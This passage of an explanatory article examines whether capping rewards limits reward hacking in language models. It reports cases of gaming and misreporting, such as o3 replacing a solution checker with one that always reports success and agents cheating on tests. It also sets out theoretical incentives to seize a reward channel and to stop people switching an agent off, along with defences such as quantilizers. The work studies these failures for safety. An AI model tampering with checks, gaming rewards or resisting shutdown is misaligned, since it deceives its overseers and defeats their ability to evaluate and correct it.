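| RE-Bench, all tasks | 39 | 128 | 30.4% |
| RE-Bench, Rust programming problems | 12 | 28 | 42.9% |
| RE-Bench, speeding up a training script | 21 | 21 | 100% |

The low rate on HCAST is weak evidence that capped scores discourage hacking. METR offers other explanations: o3 could read the whole scoring function on RE-Bench, the tasks may have been harder, and the software around the model was different. The Rust task is also evidence against the cap as the explanation, because o3 hacked it even though its score is the share of problems solved and so can't exceed 1 either. In one run, o3 replaced the function that checks solutions with one that always reports success, then submitted a trivial program for every problem.

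A cap can make hacking harder to notice. On RE-Bench, METR looked for hacks by reading the transcripts of runs with suspiciously high scores. This doesn't work on HCAST, where a hack and an honest success both score 1, so METR had another model read the transcripts. METR calls this monitor crude and thinks it may have missed some hacks.

Misunderstanding the task doesn't explain all of the cheating. After o3 had planned to copy the scorer's own answer, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it said "no" every time. Adding "Please do not reward hack" to the script task's prompt lowered the share of hacking plans from 80% to 70%, a difference of two runs in 20.

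o3 received no reward for any of these scores. METR treats its behaviour as a habit that training had probably reinforced, which makes the findings indirect evidence about bounded rewards. The counts also come from an earlier version of o3 than the one OpenAI released.

*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), collects later cases. The software company Cursor had a model audit 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at SWE-bench Pro, a programming benchmark. The auditing model judged that in 63% of the successful attempts, Claude had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. Studies disagree about whether more capable models hack more often.

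#### Hacking during training

Experiments that train a model on a flawed reward give more direct evidence. In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), Deng, Huang and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 24,000 maths problems whose prompts contained a planted loophole. The proxy reward rose to nearly 0.9 within about 50 steps. On problems without the loophole, the reward peaked at 0.505, then fell to 0.19 after one pass through the data and to zero after two. The KL coefficient was 0.001, too small for a bound on the reward to give useful protection.

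*Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes a milder case at Meta. The models read a post and a policy, reasoned step by step and decided whether the post broke it. The reward depended on whether the final label was right, and there was no KL penalty. In a typical run, the explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50, until little remained except "True" or "False".

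The label could still be correct, so this counts as hacking only because the developers also wanted an explanation, which the reward didn't measure. Factual errors also became rarer, mainly because shorter explanations contain fewer claims. Training the model on worked examples first kept the explanations in a sensible format, but the policy then tended to write plausible arguments for the expected label, and more of their claims were false. The Meta team fixed the omission by adding rewards for the quality and length of the reasoning. Capping the label reward would still have left the explanation unmeasured.

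#### An exploit worth about as much as the task

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) studied small grid games with an observed reward for the agent and a hidden score for the designer. In Boat Race, the agent earns observed reward by crossing arrow tiles in the right direction, while the hidden score measures progress around the track. The prompts showed the grid and the possible moves but not the goal.

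Qwen2.5 models of four sizes, from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, scored near the minimum before they were trained on the observed reward with GRPO. After training, they moved back and forth over a single arrow tile. In the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models, this loop earned an observed reward of about 22 but a hidden score near zero. Completing laps can earn a hidden score of almost 50.

Çağatan and Zhao blame exploration, since the models find the loop at once and never try a full lap. Another reason may be that switching from the loop to laps would have gained little reward. A much larger Qwen model that completed laps without any training on the game earned an observed reward of only 24, though Çağatan and Zhao estimate the maximum at about 50. A cap above 24 would not change how the loop and laps compare, and a cap at 22 or below would give them the same reward.

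Four changes did not fix the failures they were tested on: finer credit for individual steps, prompts that encourage exploration, a longer memory of past moves and a bonus for randomness. In Boat Race, part of the problem is that the prompt leaves out the goal. Adding an instruction to complete laps raised a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model's hidden score from −9 to 22. That test involved no training, so it doesn't show whether a model given this instruction would still learn the loop.

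In another game, where the agent loses a point at every step, the smaller models learned to walk into the water because drowning ended the episode early. Negative rewards create this bias towards stopping, and here it appeared in language models.

### Why difficulty matters more than the size of the reward

A pass-or-fail reward scores a successful exploit the same as an honest solution, so their shares of the passing responses depend on how often the model produces each. In the earlier example, where one response in a thousand was excellent, a one-in-a-million exploit with the same capped reward stayed a thousand times rarer than the excellent responses under a KL penalty. On a harder problem with the same cap, where only one response in 10 million is an honest solution, the same exploit makes up 91% of passing responses.

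Exploits may also transfer between problems more easily than genuine solutions do. Code that makes the checker report success works on every problem that uses that checker, whereas a genuine solution usually works on only one. Updates from thousands of different problems can therefore reinforce the same exploit.

METR suggests repairing the test when a monitor finds an exploit, because penalising the model for getting caught also rewards hacks that the monitor misses. Patches also have limits. Rogero reports that when Qwen's developers blocked some of the commands their agents used to find answers on the code-hosting site GitHub, the agents tried other commands.

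### Making sure of the maximum

A much stronger optimiser might go to extremes to be certain of a reward it has almost secured. Nick Bostrom describes such a case in *Superintelligence* (2014). Suppose an AI system gets a utility of 1 for making a million paperclips and no extra utility for making more. It can never be completely sure that it has counted correctly, so it always has a reason to count again or build better instruments.

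If an agent's utility is either 0 or 1, its expected utility is its probability of success. Raising that probability from 0.999 to 0.9999 gains only 0.0009, but if nothing else affects the agent's utility, that is enough to justify using any amount of resources. The remaining risks may include people switching the agent off, which would give it a reason to stop them.

Stuart Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) describes a related problem with satisficers, which accept any plan whose expected utility is above a threshold. One such plan is to become a maximiser or build one, since a maximiser will usually clear the threshold easily. The satisficer doesn't have to choose this plan, but nothing in its goal rules it out.

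Both arguments assume an agent that plans over consequences in the wider world and receives no penalty for using resources. If the second count carried a penalty of 0.001, the paperclip agent would stop after the first. But designers would have to set a penalty for every drastic action the agent might take.

A KL penalty discourages unusual behaviour without requiring a list of drastic actions. At β = 0.1, a reward gain of 0.0009 makes a plan only 0.9% more likely relative to its alternatives. At β = 0.0001, the same gain makes it about 8,000 times more likely, so this protection again depends on a reasonably large β.

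A cap also discourages an agent from taking risks when it is already likely to reach the maximum. If it has a 0.999 chance of the maximum utility of 1, an attempt to seize control that fails 1% of the time lowers its expected utility to at most 0.99. An agent with an uncapped goal might accept a 99% risk of failure for a large enough gain. Capping utility therefore removes the incentive for long shots, but the agent may still have reason to carry out drastic plans that are almost certain to work.

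### Securing the reward channel

Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne apply similar reasoning to reward itself in *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* (2022). In their main example, a box displays how well the world is going as a number between 0 and 1, and a camera passes that number to the agent as its reward. The agent's experience is consistent with its reward being either the number on the box or whatever number the camera sees.

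The agent can test these explanations by putting a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. If its reward rises to 1, it has learned that it can get the maximum without improving anything. It then has a reason to keep the paper in place and to stop anyone from removing it.

Bounding each reward doesn't remove this incentive, because the agent still wants the rewards to continue. Suppose the agent gets 1 at every step, and at each step there is a chance h that someone ends the arrangement for good. Its expected return is

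$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-h)}$$

With γ = 0.999, lowering h from 1 in 1,000 to zero raises the return from 500 to 1,000. With γ = 0.9, the same change raises the return only from 9.91 to 10. An agent that heavily discounts future reward therefore gains little from securing its reward.

Cohen and his co-authors assume that the agent forms hypotheses at least as well as people do, plans rationally under uncertainty and has no strong built-in bias towards the explanation its designers intended. They also assume that it loses little by testing the explanations and has enough options to beat people who try to stop it. They suggest that imitating people or planning over short horizons might avoid the conclusion.

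In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner questions the more basic premise that training on a reward must produce a system that wants it. He argues that training strengthens whatever computations led to the reward, whether or not they involve wanting it. If a policy never covers the camera during training, for example, training can't reinforce that behaviour.

Recent evidence makes it harder to rely on that reply alone. According to Rogero, OpenAI and Apollo Research tested how o3 behaves when its instructions conflict with what the grader rewards, and found that it followed the grader more as training went on. He also describes the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI repository Hugging Face, apparently to cheat on tests. Those agents went far outside their task, but what they did is still much less extreme than seizing resources to protect a reward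 indefinitely.

### Corrupt rewards between 0 and 1

In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) work out what an agent can achieve when some of its rewards are false. In their model, true and observed rewards both lie between 0 and 1. For example, a broken sensor in a shower might give a household robot an observed reward of 1 when the true reward is 0. They measure regret, which is how much less true reward the agent gets than the best possible policy would.

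Everitt and colleagues conclude that, without further assumptions, any agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst agent. Their argument is that for any environment with true reward R, there is another where the true reward is 1 − R and the corruption produces exactly the same observations. The agent can't tell the two apart, so it behaves identically in both, and its true rewards in them add up to 1 at every step.

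Limiting the number of corrupt states isn't enough to protect an ordinary agent. Suppose only a few of n states are corrupt, good states are common and the agent can stay in any state it likes. An agent that maximises observed reward may still settle in a corrupt state, with a regret of up to 1 − 1/n per step. An agent that treats rewards only as evidence about the true reward can do equally badly, because it can't tell which states are corrupt.

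The agent can avoid this problem if it can learn about a state's reward from other states and compare the reports. It can find the true reward from a report given in a state known to be safe, or by majority vote among more than 2k states when at most k are corrupt. For example, a supervisor in the kitchen could tell the robot that standing in the shower is worthless.

### Quantilizers

When no better information is available, a designer can limit the optimisation itself. Jessica Taylor proposed one way to do this in *Quantilizers* (2016). Her example, in the abstract published in MIRI's *New paper* (2015), is an agent that tries to make money on the stock market without caring whether it causes a crash.

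A quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as the ways people normally do the task. It ranks the actions by proxy reward, keeps the top fraction q and picks one of those at random, in proportion to their original probabilities. Discarding the other actions makes each remaining action 1/q times as likely as before, so no action's probability can increase by more than that factor.

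Let c(a) be the harm that action a does, including harm nobody has measured. If c is never negative, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_q}[c] = \sum_a \pi_q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \sum_a \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)}{q}\,c(a) = \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[c]$$

The designer doesn't need to know what the harm is. For the earlier one-in-a-million exploit that does a million units of damage, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 raises the expected damage from 1 unit to at most 100.

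The costs must be non-negative because each term in the sum has to grow when its probability does. Suppose half of the actions are harmful and cost 10, while the other half are beneficial and cost −10. The trusted distribution has an average cost of 0, so the formula would give the quantilizer an upper bound of 0 on its average cost. But if the harmful actions have the higher proxy rewards, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 chooses only those and has an average cost of 10.

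No method with the same guarantee can achieve a higher proxy reward than the quantilizer. If a policy made some action more than 1/q times as likely as before, a cost that fell entirely on that action would break the bound. The quantilizer does best within this limit because it raises the highest-scoring actions to the limit first.

A hard cap can have nearly the same effect. If the cap is set at the level that the top 1% of responses reach and the KL penalty is very weak, the best policy is almost exactly a quantilizer with q = 0.01. A cap can therefore limit hidden harm as a quantilizer does, provided that a penalty or some other rule keeps the tied responses in their original proportions.

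The guarantee weakens quickly over a sequence of decisions. An agent that quantilizes ten successive actions with q = 0.1 can make a particular sequence 10 billion times as likely as it is under the base distribution. Quantilizing whole plans avoids this, but requires a trusted distribution over plans. A very small q also offers little protection, since a quantilizer with a q of one in a million optimises about as hard as picking the best of a million samples. If q is large, the agent does little better than the people it learned from.

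#### Quantilizing over states

Everitt and colleagues adapted the idea to corrupt rewards. Their agent explores every state, picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ, and stays there. Suppose that at most k of n states are corrupt and that at least a fraction 1 − δ of states reach the threshold. The chance of picking a corrupt state is then at most k/((1 − δ)n), so the average true reward is at least

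$$\delta\left(1-\frac{k}{(1-\delta)\,n}\right)$$

The best threshold is δ = 1 − √(k/n), which guarantees a true reward of at least (1 − √(k/n))². If one state in 1,000 is corrupt, the agent loses at most about 0.06 of true reward per step.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* reports an experiment on a grid of 25 squares. One corrupt square had an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0, while one, two or four goal squares each had a true reward of 0.9. The table shows the average true reward over 100 runs. Q-learning is a standard algorithm that learns the value of each action, and its softmax version chooses actions more randomly.

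| Goal squares | Q-learning | Softmax | Quantilizing, δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.035 | 0.378 | 0.133 | 0.049 |
| 2 | 0.031 | 0.074 | 0.594 | 0.621 | 0.504 |
| 4 | 0.009 | 0.111 | 0.738 | 0.666 | 0.765 |

Quantilizing helped most when goal squares outnumbered the corrupt one. Results varied widely between runs because an agent that picked the corrupt square stayed there. The first row is puzzling, because all three thresholds leave the same two squares to choose from, and an even choice would give 0.45. The agent in the experiment must have behaved differently from the simple definition.

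The softmax column shows that randomness alone isn't enough. If most actions lead to the corrupt state, choosing actions at random also leads there. Everitt and colleagues therefore sample from states, so that a corrupt state doesn't become more likely just because there are many ways to reach it. Their version for agents that can't stay in one place has a much weaker guarantee and needs too much computation to be practical.

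### Set-points instead of ceilings

A cap makes an agent indifferent to excess, while a set-point reward penalises it. Such rewards are also called homeostatic, after the way the body keeps its temperature and blood sugar within a healthy range. A simple version is

$$r(x) = -(x-s)^2$$

where x is the measured quantity and s is its target. With a target of 10 paperclips, making 1,000 earns −980,100, whereas under a cap at 10 it would earn the same as making 10. ξ-PPO, which holds each reward at its threshold, applies the same principle to average scores during training.

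Set-points with a squared penalty also favour balance between several targets. Missing one target by 2 loses 4 points, while missing two targets by 1 each loses 2. An agent can't make up for falling short of one target by exceeding another.

However, the agent still has an incentive to tighten its control over anything that could disturb the result, because its expected penalty is the squared distance between its average output and the target, plus the variance. If its output averages exactly the target of 10 with a standard deviation of 1, its expected reward is −1. Reducing the standard deviation to 0.1 raises the expected reward to −0.01. The agent could also falsify the measurement, since a sensor stuck at 10 earns the maximum reward.

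In a set of 2025 experiments called BioBlue, Roland Pihlakas and colleagues tested whether language models could keep simulated quantities near set targets over many steps. The models often managed this at first, then stopped keeping to the targets and pushed a single quantity ever higher. The experiments gave the models instructions in prompts and did not train them on a homeostatic reward, so they show that stating a target may not be enough. They did not test how well a model would learn from a reward that penalises excess.

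### Satisfying the wish for a high score

*Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* (Redwood Research, 2026) assumes that training will sometimes reinforce hacking and aims to make the resulting motive harmless. A spillway is a channel that carries excess water safely around a dam. Before reinforcement learning begins, developers would teach the model to want a good score on its current task and nothing beyond it. If training then rewards a hack, it should strengthen this limited motive instead of a more dangerous one, such as a desire for long-term power.

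In deployment, developers would tell the model that it will get the maximum score whatever it does, as long as it does nothing dangerous. An honest failure would then earn as much as a successful hack, whereas a cap equalises rewards only for outcomes above it. The model's other motives would decide what it does, so it could admit that it can't fix a program instead of tampering with the tests.

The model has to believe the promise. If it assigns a 1% chance to the promise being false, and a hack would then raise its score from 0 to 1, the hack still raises its expected score by 0.01. That gain may not matter to a model that also wants to help the user. For a model with no other motive, even a small doubt could be enough to make it hack, as in the paperclip example. Redwood Research therefore wants the model to trust what developers say about its score and to keep stable motives throughout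 deployment.

The proposal depends on good motives surviving alongside the wish for a high score, and Redwood Research treats this as a major uncertainty. Training might also teach hacks as reflexes, such as always ending a program early to avoid its tests, and satisfying the wish for a high score would have no effect on these. A satisfied model might stop trying hard, because it had learned to use its skills only in pursuit of a score. Teaching a model that seeking a high score is acceptable could also make it hack earlier and more often during training. Redwood Research's experiments were still under way when it published the proposal.
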